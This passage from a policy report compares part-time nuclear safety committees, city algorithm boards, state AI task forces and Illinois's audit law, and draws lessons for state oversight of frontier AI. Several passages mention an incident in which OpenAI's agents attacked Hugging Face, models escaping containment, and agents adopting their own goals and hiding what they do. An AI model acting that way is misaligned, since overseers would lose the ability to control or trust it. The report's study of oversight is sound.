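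| | Diablo Canyon committee | New Mexico group | US waste board | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 part-time members | About 15 full-time staff | Up to 11 part-time members | 60 part-time members |
| Who chooses them | Governor, attorney general and Energy Commission chair, one each | The state, later a state university | The president, from National Academy of Sciences nominees | European Commission |
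| Pay | $10,800 a year plus $270 an hour | Salaries | Daily rate based on a senior federal salary | Only for tasks the AI Office requests |
| Support | Technical consultants and a lawyer | Its own staff | Up to 10 professional staff | Commission staff |
| Source of money | Electricity customers | Department of Energy | Nuclear Waste Fund, through Congress | European Commission |
| Access | Yearly examination and extra visits | Department data and its own monitoring | Department records, including drafts | Documents the AI Office agrees to request |

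### Diablo Canyon

The California Public Utilities Commission created the committee in 1988 as part of a settlement over what customers would pay for the plant's electricity. The three members serve staggered three-year terms, and no single official can replace them all.

The hourly fee covers public meetings, and any other work beyond the first 40 hours a year. A member who spent 36 hours in meetings and 300 hours on other work would earn about $91,000, and three such members would cost about $272,000. Together they would give the state about 1,000 hours, nearly as many as the fifteen volunteers in the earlier hours budget, but all three would be specialists working on a single plant.

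Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owns the plant, compares this pay each year with what it pays its own advisers. PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee Third Restatement Charter and Compensation Letter* (2023) lists pay of $250 to $300 an hour for the consultants on the company's internal safety committee. PG&E proposes its overseers' pay, which is odd, but state regulators approve the rates and the committee can comment first.

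Much of the work happens between public meetings. On three days in March 2023, one member and two consultants met plant staff and management to discuss a recent emergency exercise and long-range plans for equipment, according to Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter's *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* (2023). The three also met the senior inspector whom the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at the plant. California's *Public Utilities Code* protects the committee's right to make such visits and requires the operator to respond to the committee every year.

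It is harder to name a technical judgment that PG&E reversed because of the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee. Opponents of the plant argue, for example, that decades of radiation have made the steel of one reactor vessel dangerously brittle. The committee has published an expert's replies to questions about the vessel. That gives the public an answer from someone other than PG&E, but PG&E did not reverse its position.

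A separate part-time panel challenged PG&E more directly, over earthquakes. State regulators had formed it from scientists and officials at other public agencies to review the company's seismic studies. In 2013 it questioned PG&E's estimate of how stiff the rock under the plant was, because softer rock could mean stronger shaking. PG&E then took more measurements at the site, though the panel still had doubts in 2015. Sam Blakeslee, a geophysicist and former state senator who had written the law behind the seismic research, complained in his 2014 *Written Statement* to a US Senate committee that PG&E kept finding larger earthquake threats while adopting methods that predicted less shaking. Although the panel got PG&E to do more work, it couldn't make the federal regulator, the NRC, agree with it, and the NRC allowed the plant to keep running.

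Local opponents have long doubted that the safety committee is useful. In 1991 the California Public Utilities Commission rejected a petition from San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and others to disband the committee as ineffective. Members of Mothers for Peace now attend the committee's meetings, and in 2026 they supported a candidate for one of its seats, so they evidently consider it worth influencing, even if they may still think it achieves little.

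That candidate, Michael Quinn, was competing with Per Peterson, a Berkeley professor who had served since 2004. Peterson also works part-time as chief nuclear officer of Kairos Power, which is developing a new type of reactor. The state found no conflict of interest, because the rules on income and investments cover only PG&E and its affiliates. Six people wrote in support of Quinn. Only Robert Budnitz, who had served on the committee with Peterson, wrote in support of Peterson. The rules also exclude anyone who has supported or opposed PG&E as a witness in cases about the plant, which keeps out some well-informed critics as well as supporters. If a state copied these rules for AI, an employee of one developer could oversee another.

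### New Mexico's full-time team

The Department of Energy buries waste from making nuclear weapons at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a deep salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The waste contains plutonium and similar elements. New Mexico created the Environmental Evaluation Group in 1978, years before the first waste arrived, to check the department's claims that the site would be safe.

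The department paid for the group but had little control over it. According to the Southwest Research and Information Center, a New Mexico advocacy group, the department did not choose the group's staff or the subjects they studied, or approve reports before publication. The group published 90 technical reports in 26 years. It also ran its own radiation monitoring around the site, so some of its evidence did not come from the department.

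The group's best-known early success came from pressing for more drilling to find out whether pressurized brine lay beneath the salt. Such brine could carry radioactive material to the surface if someone later drilled through the repository. In 1981 the department deepened an existing borehole about a mile north of the center of the site and struck brine. It then moved the planned waste rooms south.

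A few years later the group and the department disagreed about the container for trucking waste to WIPP. The department's first design had vents and only one sealed barrier. The group argued that the container should meet the NRC's standards for commercial shipments of plutonium, which required two barriers. The department dropped the design and developed a container with two, which the NRC certified in 1989.

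The group's work continued after the repository opened in March 1999. *Ongoing Operational and Regulatory Issues at WIPP* (Silva, Channell and colleagues, 2001) listed unresolved questions about transport, more radioactive types of waste and how the department identified what was in each container.

The department cut off the oversight group's funding in 2004. It accused the group of mismanaging its finances, according to *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group*, a campaign group's notice. A 1981 agreement with New Mexico required the department to "assist the State in obtaining the resources" for an independent review, which is weaker than a promise to pay for one. The Las Vegas Sun reported in *Officials point to cuts in New Mexico's funding* (2004) that the group was due to close by the end of April. Officials in Nevada, where the department wanted to bury spent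 nuclear fuel, called the closure a good reason not to accept federal benefits in exchange for a repository.

The cut came soon after a workshop on whether WIPP could take some tank waste from the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, and the cut disrupted the group's planned report. Even if the financial complaint was justified, the department could end a quarter-century of technical review without having to win a technical argument against the group.

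Ten years later, a drum burst underground at WIPP and released radiation, closing the repository for nearly three years. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with an absorbent that reacted with the waste. The old group had studied how the department checked drums' contents, but nobody can say whether it would have caught this mistake.

### The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board

Congress created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board in 1987, when it told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a repository for spent fuel. Members cannot work for the department or its waste contractors. The board can only make recommendations, but the department must give it the records it requests, including drafts and unfinished work. Its spending has ranged from about $2 million to $5 million a year since 1991, according to OpenTheBooks' *Nuclear Waste Technical Review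 Board*.

In the 1990s the board wanted the department to dig a second tunnel across the part of the mountain where the waste would go, because the main tunnel ran along one side and exposed too little of the rock that would surround most of the waste. The department eventually agreed and finished the second tunnel in 1998, which let its researchers study that rock directly.

The board's 2003 dispute with the department was more serious. The department planned to let heat from the waste keep the tunnels above the boiling point of water for centuries, and said its metal containers would survive. The board concluded that salts in dust on the containers could absorb moisture, form a hot brine and start widespread corrosion. In 2004 the department presented new evidence that the most worrying kind of brine was unlikely to form at those temperatures. The board accepted this and withdrew part of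 its objection, though it still had questions about corrosion at lower temperatures.

The board and the department both handled this episode fairly well. The board had no laboratory, but it found a possible flaw in a very expensive design because it had access to the department's work and understood the chemistry. The department had to answer with data, and the board changed its mind when the data were good.

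The board is less secure than its technical record might suggest. In January 2025 the Trump administration asked every member except the chair to resign, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Independent nuclear waste board members asked to resign* (2025). Two months later, the board was still waiting for the White House to clarify the members' status, according to Nuclear Newswire's *NWTRB asks DOE, Congress to take action on geologic repository* (2025). Nine members nevertheless contributed to a letter urging action on a repository. The National Academy of Sciences nominates members, which helps keep unqualified people off the board, but a president can still try to remove qualified members.

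### The EU's sixty experts

The European Union has the closest AI equivalent to these panels. The European Commission opened applications on June 16, 2025, and appointed 60 experts on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The experts serve renewable two-year terms and cannot work for or have a contract with any AI provider. This rule is much stricter than Diablo Canyon's because it covers the whole industry. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also asked candidates to disclose five years of relevant jobs, consulting and research support.

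The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the act's more heavily regulated category. An alert needs a majority of the panel, or 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, require changes or close the alert without acting.

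The panel can't demand documents from a company itself. The member leading a task can ask the AI Office to request them, but only with the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. If the office agrees, only that member and the task's contributors can see the documents, and only for a limited time.

These rules protect trade secrets, but they are poorly suited to urgent warnings. Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but they are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested. The experts most worried about a model might have to write the warning for free, without confidential evidence, and then persuade 31 people to support it. Paying for the first few days of work on any alert that a handful of members support would be a cheap improvement.

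The panel's early record is modest. On October 9, 2026, about twelve weeks after Hugging Face reported the attack by OpenAI's agents, it held a special meeting on loss of control. Members then supplied questions for the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which asked about every case of a model escaping containment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiry the first test of the EU's enforcement. In late November the panel met in person for the first time and was still deciding the scope of its initial work on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no alerts.

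Less than six months is too short to call this a failure. The panel has already helped full-time officials ask better questions, which is much easier for people with other jobs than running an investigation. But the panel also depends on companies reporting incidents. One of its members, Maarten Herbosch, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that developers may not have to report future incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

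The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded faster to the same incident. It announced its assessment in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) on September 21, more than two weeks before the EU panel's special meeting. The UN panel's 40 experts could publish quickly because they were assessing the evidence for governments rather than preparing legal action against a company. A quick assessment helps a legislature that needs an explanation, but a state deciding whether to accept a company's account of an incident also needs access to the company's records.

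### Do the nuclear lessons carry over?

Diablo Canyon's two reactors have run since the mid-1980s, so much of what Peterson learned about them in 2004 was still useful in 2026. The committee typically meets publicly three times a year, and an AI developer could easily have a new model ready by each meeting.

Nuclear experts also have more public science to work with than AI experts do. The waste board and the Department of Energy could settle much of their argument about corrosion with experiments on metal and salt, but an unreleased AI model is available only from its developer.

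Finding independent members is harder too. In 2023, PG&E described the Diablo Canyon committee's members as a retired NRC judge, an industry consultant and a professor. The company's own safety committee relied on retired executives and a retired regulator. AI has few retirees with experience of the newest models, because most people who have built one still work for a developer. But the EU filled all 60 of its seats, mostly with academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The members include Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. Former employees like them may be the closest equivalent to retired nuclear engineers, although their inside knowledge will go out of date much sooner. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most prominent scientists, sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN one, so states can't assume that another willing expert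 is always available, even though a state committee would need only three members.

A part-time committee would do better to focus on how a developer works than on each new model. Security, monitoring and emergency plans change more slowly than models do, and they resemble much of what the Diablo Canyon committee examines. The UN panel's immediate lesson from the Hugging Face incident was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. A retired security engineer who had never trained a language model could have checked those practices. The panel's more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Judging whether a company has fixed that problem takes specialists with access to its models and training records.

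All three nuclear bodies also worked alongside full-time federal regulators. The NRC inspects Diablo Canyon and would have to license a repository for spent fuel, while the Environmental Protection Agency certified WIPP. The outside experts could focus on a few difficult questions because the regulators handled routine inspections. The EU panel has similar support from the AI Office. An American state has no federal AI regulator to rely on, so a part-time state committee would need at least one full-time technical employee to follow developers between meetings.

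The evidence for these panels is strongest where reviewers had a narrow subject, good access and enough paid support to follow an argument for years. The evidence that they made anyone safer is weaker, partly because Diablo Canyon can't be compared with an identical plant that had no committee. Panels that lasted or won a dispute also leave more records than panels that quietly failed.

A state could afford to copy the Diablo Canyon arrangement for AI. If three members worked the hours in the earlier example and two consultants worked 600 hours each at the same rate, a committee would cost about $600,000 a year before travel and legal advice. California's governor proposed about the same amount for the emergency office's entire role under SB 53. A state could begin with a committee for one or two of the most advanced developers and charge those developers for it. AI specialists would probably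 want more than $270 an hour. Lawmakers would also have to give the committee a right to visit, since none of the three state laws requires developers to admit such a committee.

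## Task forces and boards that have already examined algorithms

For about a decade, American cities and states have asked unpaid groups to examine algorithms, mostly ones the government itself uses. Some of these groups changed policy, even though they had no firm right to inspect what they were advising on, unlike the Diablo Canyon committee, and there is no sign that any of them tested a system.

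### New York City's task force

In 2018 New York's city council passed a law requiring the mayor to appoint a task force on automated decision systems, software that makes decisions or helps officials make them. PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) reports that the city used these systems for tasks such as assessing risks to children and classifying jail inmates. The law gave the task force eighteen months to advise on six questions, including how residents could get an explanation of a decision and how the city could find out whether a system discriminated.

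The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had 17 members and three co-chairs, all unpaid. They included Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University; Solon Barocas, who studied fairness in machine learning at Cornell and Microsoft; and the head of Columbia University's Data Science Institute. Few state AI task forces will have better-qualified members. Nine of the twenty worked for the city, and other city employees arranged the meetings and did research.

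The members could not get information about the city's systems. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019) complained that, almost a year in, the city had "not identified even a single system" despite numerous requests. Only the day before, officials had suggested that two examples might follow at some point. The members had also begun designing a standard questionnaire, the "ADS Card", for the people who built or ran each system. The city had them abandon it at the start of 2019, for reasons Stoyanovich and Barocas said were unclear.

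City officials cited privacy and security as reasons for refusing to provide information. Stoyanovich and Barocas answered that the task force should consider both, but nobody could weigh them against openness without basic facts about real systems. They asked the council to give task force members legal authority to demand information if the city kept refusing. The original law gave members no such authority, and it expressly protected proprietary information and police operations from disclosure.

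The city eventually agreed on a legal review procedure, and the task force looked at four examples, from the police, fire, education and transportation departments, but did no testing. Three of those departments had an official on the task force from the start, so the delay had little to do with finding someone who knew the systems.

The members had some disagreements that better access would not have settled. The law defined an automated decision system so broadly that a spreadsheet formula might count. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it covered every important system, while others thought agencies would waste effort on trivial ones. After months of debate, they gave up on a new definition and proposed criteria for deciding which systems deserved attention first. They also disagreed about whether a new central office should have enforcement powers and how much detail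 agencies should have to report.

The final report contains only what the members could agree on, which sometimes meant choosing vaguer wording. It has 27 detailed recommendations, ten of them labeled "general" because they don't answer any one of the law's six questions in particular. In *Confronting Black Boxes*, an outside review published the following month, Richardson (2019) treated the opacity of both the city's process and the software as a problem. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that city officials defended themselves after one member publicly criticized them.

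When the task force's report came out, Mayor Bill de Blasio responded by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer, as StateScoop's *New York City releases algorithm task force report* noted. His successor, Eric Adams, abolished the post. The council then passed a law in 2022 that kept most of the reporting duties, according to City & State (2023), so agencies still have to list their algorithmic tools every year.

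That is progress for a city that in April 2019 would not name one system to its own advisers. But the lists depend on what agencies choose to report, and state auditors criticized the city for this in 2026. According to City & State (2026), the city replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools. The list may be longer because agencies report more fully or because they use more software.

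### The audit of Local Law 144

New York City also regulates algorithms that private employers use. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that rely heavily on software to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor each year to check the software for bias, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software.

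The central figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the group selected most often

The auditor calculates ratios of pass rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. These ratios make a bias audit much easier to read than an AI developer's account of its catastrophic risks. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, also has full-time staff.

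In December 2025 the state comptroller's office published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that the possible violations concerned the quality, data and methods of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, and the public posting of results. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's figures match theirs.

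Nobody has confirmed the 17 possible violations, and one company could account for several, so they don't establish a rate of violation. The sample came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had published something, so it would exclude employers that ignored the law altogether. Even so, if only six of the 17 were actual violations, the department would have missed at least five.

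The auditors and the department read the same companies' published audits, and neither tested a hiring tool, so the auditors' better result did not come from secret records or a laboratory. The auditors blamed the department for not using its own enforcement workbook and not consulting the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department had acknowledged its limited technical ability and arranged for that office to help, but did not consistently ask for help, even when deciding whether a tool fell under the law.

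If a state plans to give its AI office experts on call, staff without technical training may not notice which cases need one. A rule that staff must consult an expert at fixed points, such as before closing a file, would cost very little and would not rely on them to spot those cases.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints to see why. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Job applicants may also not know that software rejected them. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

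In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office, check whether companies renewed their bias audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. Demonstrations would bring officials closer to the software than they have been, although the companies would probably choose what to show. The department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate all 17 of the auditors' findings. Without those investigations, nobody will know whether the auditors' judgment was sound either.

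### Police technology in Oakland

Oakland, California, created its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents learned that the city was quietly extending a surveillance network from the port to the streets. A city department that wants to use surveillance technology, such as a license plate reader, must first explain it to the commission's nine volunteers, who advise the city council on whether to approve it.

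The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) describes several early successes. The council adopted a policy drafted by the commission that requires police to get a warrant before using a device that locates phones by imitating a cellphone tower. The commission's inquiry into a 2017 immigration raid uncovered a little-known agreement with federal immigration authorities, which the council later ended. The city banned facial recognition software in 2019. Volunteers could do this work well because the questions were mostly about what the police should be allowed to do, and nobody had to measure how well a device performed.

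License plate readers were harder to assess, because the commission needed police records to judge whether their benefits justified the loss of privacy. The chair, Brian Hofer, began asking for the records in 2019, and the police told him to file a public-records request like any other citizen. The records he did receive showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans. The police also admitted that they kept scans for two years, although their policy allowed only six months, and that they had done no audits for 2016 to 2018.

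In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead told the police to hand over the documents. Hofer was still dissatisfied that September and sued the city as a private citizen, which the city's surveillance law allows anyone to do. Two other members had privately asked him whether they should resign in protest.

Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, blamed misunderstandings and outdated auditing software. In GovTech's *Does Your City Need a Local Privacy Commission?*, he said members were supposed to need only a few hours of reading before each meeting. He was the only city employee assigned to support the commission, which had no lawyer, and he had several other jobs. Even when the police did supply figures, members lacked the clearance to check them against police databases and were, as Hofer put it, "forced to take things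 at face value".

Hofer wants an inspector general with full-time staff to examine the raw data on the volunteers' behalf. Seattle came closer to this in 2021, when its privacy program had 18 people, three of them working full-time on the city's surveillance law. An inspector would have helped in Oakland, as would a council willing to act on what the commission had already found.

The commission lost again in 2025, when the police sought a $2.25 million contract with the camera company Flock Safety. Members voted 4–2 against the contract because of the risks of sharing data, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). More than 100 people, most of them opposed, signed up to speak at a council committee's November meeting, and the committee tied 2–2, Oakland North reported in *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council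 committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The full council approved the contract 7–1 in December. Rowena Brown, one of the two members who had blocked it in committee, voted in favor, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission is still active. Its *Draft Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that in June members reviewed the police department's annual report on its license plate readers, with five people voting.

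### San Diego's backlog

San Diego adopted a similar system in 2022 but began with far more technology to review. City departments had listed about 400 items, more than half of them from the police, though the list was rough and included duplicates and ordinary video-meeting software. The San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst's *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022) found one city post, with $162,000, devoted entirely to carrying out the new law. For each item, staff had to write a use policy and an impact report, hold community meetings and go before the board. They originally had a year to get every item approved.

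At a 2023 meeting, the board's chair said the board had not fully reviewed any of the roughly 300 technologies then covered. StateScoop reported that the council was extending the deadline to September 2026, which the board could meet only by reviewing seven or eight technologies a month. Vice chair Pegah Parsi told Courthouse News that she spent up to 100 hours on the work in some months, compared with the six hours a month allotted to a volunteer in the earlier hours budget.

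Mayor Todd Gloria thought the law could halt city operations. In early 2024 the council adopted his proposals to exempt some technology from review, including security cameras at public buildings and a police database. Three of the board's nine members left between February and April 2024, and after a fourth resigned in June, too few remained to hold a meeting.

The mayor chose the members, and he had sent the council no new names that year. His office told KPBS that the seats were hard to fill because they demanded a lot of work and specific qualifications (*San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled*, 2024). For example, one had to go to an expert in computer hardware or encryption, and another to an accountant or auditor. But twelve people had applied in the past year, and his office had interviewed three in six months. One former member thought the delay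 was deliberate. Meanwhile, the police took a plan for looser rules on streetlight cameras straight to a council committee, which approved it. The council appointed new members at the end of July.

Since then the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board has had some influence on how departments account for their technology. In a memo on the *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025), the board criticized the police for using performance measures inconsistently and asked the council to approve the report only with changes. In March 2026 it issued a compliance guide for departments.

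Boards still can't review technology they don't know about. In December 2025 San Diego acquired Flock Nova, software that combines police data from license plate readers, emergency calls and other sources. Officials decided it was exempt from review because it analyzed data from technology the city had already approved, and they told neither the privacy board nor the council, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). The board's chair, Tim Blood, did not dispute the decision but wanted members to have a say in close cases. The police say they are not using the software.

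AI developers have a similar advantage with critical safety incidents. Reporters eventually found the contract in San Diego, but an incident inside an AI company may leave nothing for reporters to find unless an employee talks.

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) record that by July 2026 the list of technologies awaiting review had fallen to 24, spread over about eleven departments. Exemptions and the removal of duplicates probably explain much of the drop from 300. The board expected to start reviewing the 24 by September, the month of the deadline, and departments were still preparing the documents.

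Both boards would have done better with more paid help, but politics seems to explain much of the difference between them. Oakland's commission won its early victories with a council that was ready to restrict the police, while San Diego's board relied on appointments by a mayor who disliked the law.

Paid staff could also get involved earlier. Mares (2025), in *TRUST Ordinance Compliance*, a presentation to the San Diego board, compared the city with Portland, Oregon, whose core privacy team had two privacy specialists, two equity specialists and a lawyer. Mares pointed out that a reviewer who assesses a project during design can get the department to change the location, the data or the contract. Once those choices are final, a reviewer can do little more than describe the risks and suggest rules for use. Volunteers who meet occasionally will usually get involved at that later stage.

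### Statewide task forces

Washington State's legislature created an AI task force in 2024, run by the state Attorney General's Office. Its subject was much broader than any city board's and included AI in health care, schools, policing and jobs. The final list of 19 members included four legislators, two from each party, and representatives of unions, retailers, the police and civil liberties groups. Magdalena Balazinska, who directs the University of Washington's computer science school, was the only academic. Three members came from technology companies or their trade association, including a Salesforce executive who held the seat for the LGBTQ+ community.

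Washington's task force and its subcommittees held 35 meetings, nine of them for the full group. It published reports in December 2024, December 2025 and July 2026, with 11 recommendations in total. It also commissioned a study of AI's risks and benefits, a study of existing state and federal law, and a survey of how workers felt about AI. The survey gave the task force some evidence of its own, which most task forces never get, but only about workers' opinions, and none of the three studies tested an AI system.

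The final report came out after the legislature's 2026 session, so it is too early to judge its effect. The four legislators can sponsor bills based on it in January, which New York City's outside academics could not do. A task force with legislators on it may also avoid ideas that could not pass, which would make its record look better than its advice was.

Washington has also debated a permanent successor with its own funding. It could answer questions while bills are under consideration and notice when a recommendation has gone out of date. Skeptics could fairly ask what a second advisory group would add after the first met 35 times. The task force never had anyone who could evaluate AI systems, so a successor would add the most if its funding paid for such a person rather than for more meetings.

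Maryland's AI workgroup is even larger, with about 33 members. If all of them attended a two-hour meeting, each could speak for less than four minutes. New York City's task force struggled to coordinate 20 people, partly because the lawyers, technologists and officials had to explain their fields to each other. A group as large as Maryland's is good at finding out who would object to a proposal, but for technical work it would have to split into smaller groups, as Washington did, preferably with a paid employee supporting each one.

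### California's expert group

The most influential of these groups was temporary and had no authority. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three scholars for advice on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, who leads Berkeley's college of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment. Researchers from universities and policy institutes helped them write a report. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and finished the report in June.

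The experts reviewed published research and looked at how governments had handled other industries, including tobacco, whose companies knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. They tested no models. They recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. They took no position on any bill.

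State Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. It consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. About three weeks after the final report, he added the transparency and incident-reporting duties that became its core. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

The timing is good evidence that the report mattered, but most of the ideas did not come from it. SB 1047 had also contained safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The experts gave Wiener a version of those ideas that the governor had asked for and could hardly dismiss. New York City's task force had comparable expertise, but it worked for the mayor whose departments it was examining.

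A short project suited this kind of advice because the experts needed only to understand the field from public sources and write clearly. They did not have to decide whether any company's claim was true, so their success is poor evidence that a similar group could. Lawmakers adopted the experts' advice on disclosure more readily than their advice on outside checks. SB 53 does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and it gives independent researchers who test a model no legal protection from the company that made it.

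## Audits by outside firms

A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to a California Assembly analysis, the requirement would have started late to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require the audits. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, then dropped it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its version in SB 315, which requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside firm for a yearly audit from January 2028.

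An outside audit lets a state use specialists it doesn't employ. The auditor supplies the experts, the developer pays for them, and they can read confidential files that the state never sees. The state only has to read one report instead of checking the files itself. But it has to trust the auditor, who needs both the skill to find problems and a reason to report them.

### What Illinois requires

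The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know about the safety of frontier models. But the state does not license or approve auditors, so the developer makes the first judgment about who is competent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the results. The act sets no limit on how many years in a row a firm may audit the same developer.

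The text of Illinois's AI safety act, published by the Illinois General Assembly, limits the audit to one section of the act, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and misleading statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the act's obligations. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section. An auditor still has to check whether the developer follows its own published procedure for identifying incidents, and might come across an unreported one, but the act doesn't require the auditor to search for them.

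Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a finding six months later. The act does not mention running tests on a model or interviewing employees. An auditor could argue that some checks need both, and the developer could refuse to allow either.

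Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself, under the same rules as for its other published documents. If the agency asks for the report, it still gets a redacted version. The act nonetheless exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one. The Attorney General could presumably seek one in a lawsuit.

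### Reading the redacted copy

The table lists the report's required contents, except the lead auditor's signature, and what an official without AI training could do with each.

| Required in the report | What a generalist could check | What the copy may not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer substantially complied | Whether the auditor reached a clear conclusion | Whether the evidence supports it |
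| Material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommendations | Whether last year's problems have returned | Deviations the auditor missed or thought minor |
| The developer's internal controls, meaning its procedures for making staff follow its policies | Which executive is responsible, and for what | Whether that executive has ever delayed a release |
| The people who worked on the audit | Their previous jobs | Who did the difficult technical work |
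| Conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them | Whether the declared ties look serious | Undeclared ties |
| Methods and the kinds of information reviewed | Whether the auditor relied only on documents | Whether the developer chose the documents |

A generalist can learn a fair amount from audit reports, especially by comparing those of several developers. New York City's experience with bias audits suggests that many officials won't. The city's enforcement staff missed possible violations that state auditors later found in the same companies' audits.

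METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples withheld from the public, and a developer could redact similar material from an audit report. An auditor who has seen the material can take it into account in the conclusion, but the agency would have to rely on the auditor's judgment with no way to check it.

A redacted report also does not show whether the framework was any good, because a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still receive a clean audit.

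### The argument over standards

Trade groups fought the audit requirement throughout May and June 2026. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called it an impossible burden because companies would face penalties of up to $3 million even though there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods. CTA, another trade group, told the bill's sponsor that there were not enough qualified auditors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, in its *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026), asked Governor Pritzker to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut were doing. It wanted the state to find out whether credible auditors existed, what standards they would apply and whether they needed a license.

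These groups were mostly right about the facts, and supporters of audits have made similar points. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a voluntary 2023 framework from the federal standards agency as the only generally recognized one for managing AI risk. The research report summarized in Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing* recommends introducing accreditation for auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

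Waiting for a study might not have helped much, though. Virginia gave its technology commission $25,000 to answer most of the same questions.

NYU Stern offers two replies to the trade groups. First, developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the law will create demand for auditors and methods. Second, the audit only checks a developer against its own framework and doesn't require anyone to agree on how safe a model should be.

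The second reply is convincing where a framework makes definite promises. If a company says that an outside group will test every new model before release, an auditor can ask for the contracts and dated test reports without needing a national standard. But some frameworks include wording such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which NYU Stern cites as an example of a commitment that nobody can audit. A company that consulted no outsiders would fail on that point if it had promised to consult them, but pass if it had said only that it might.

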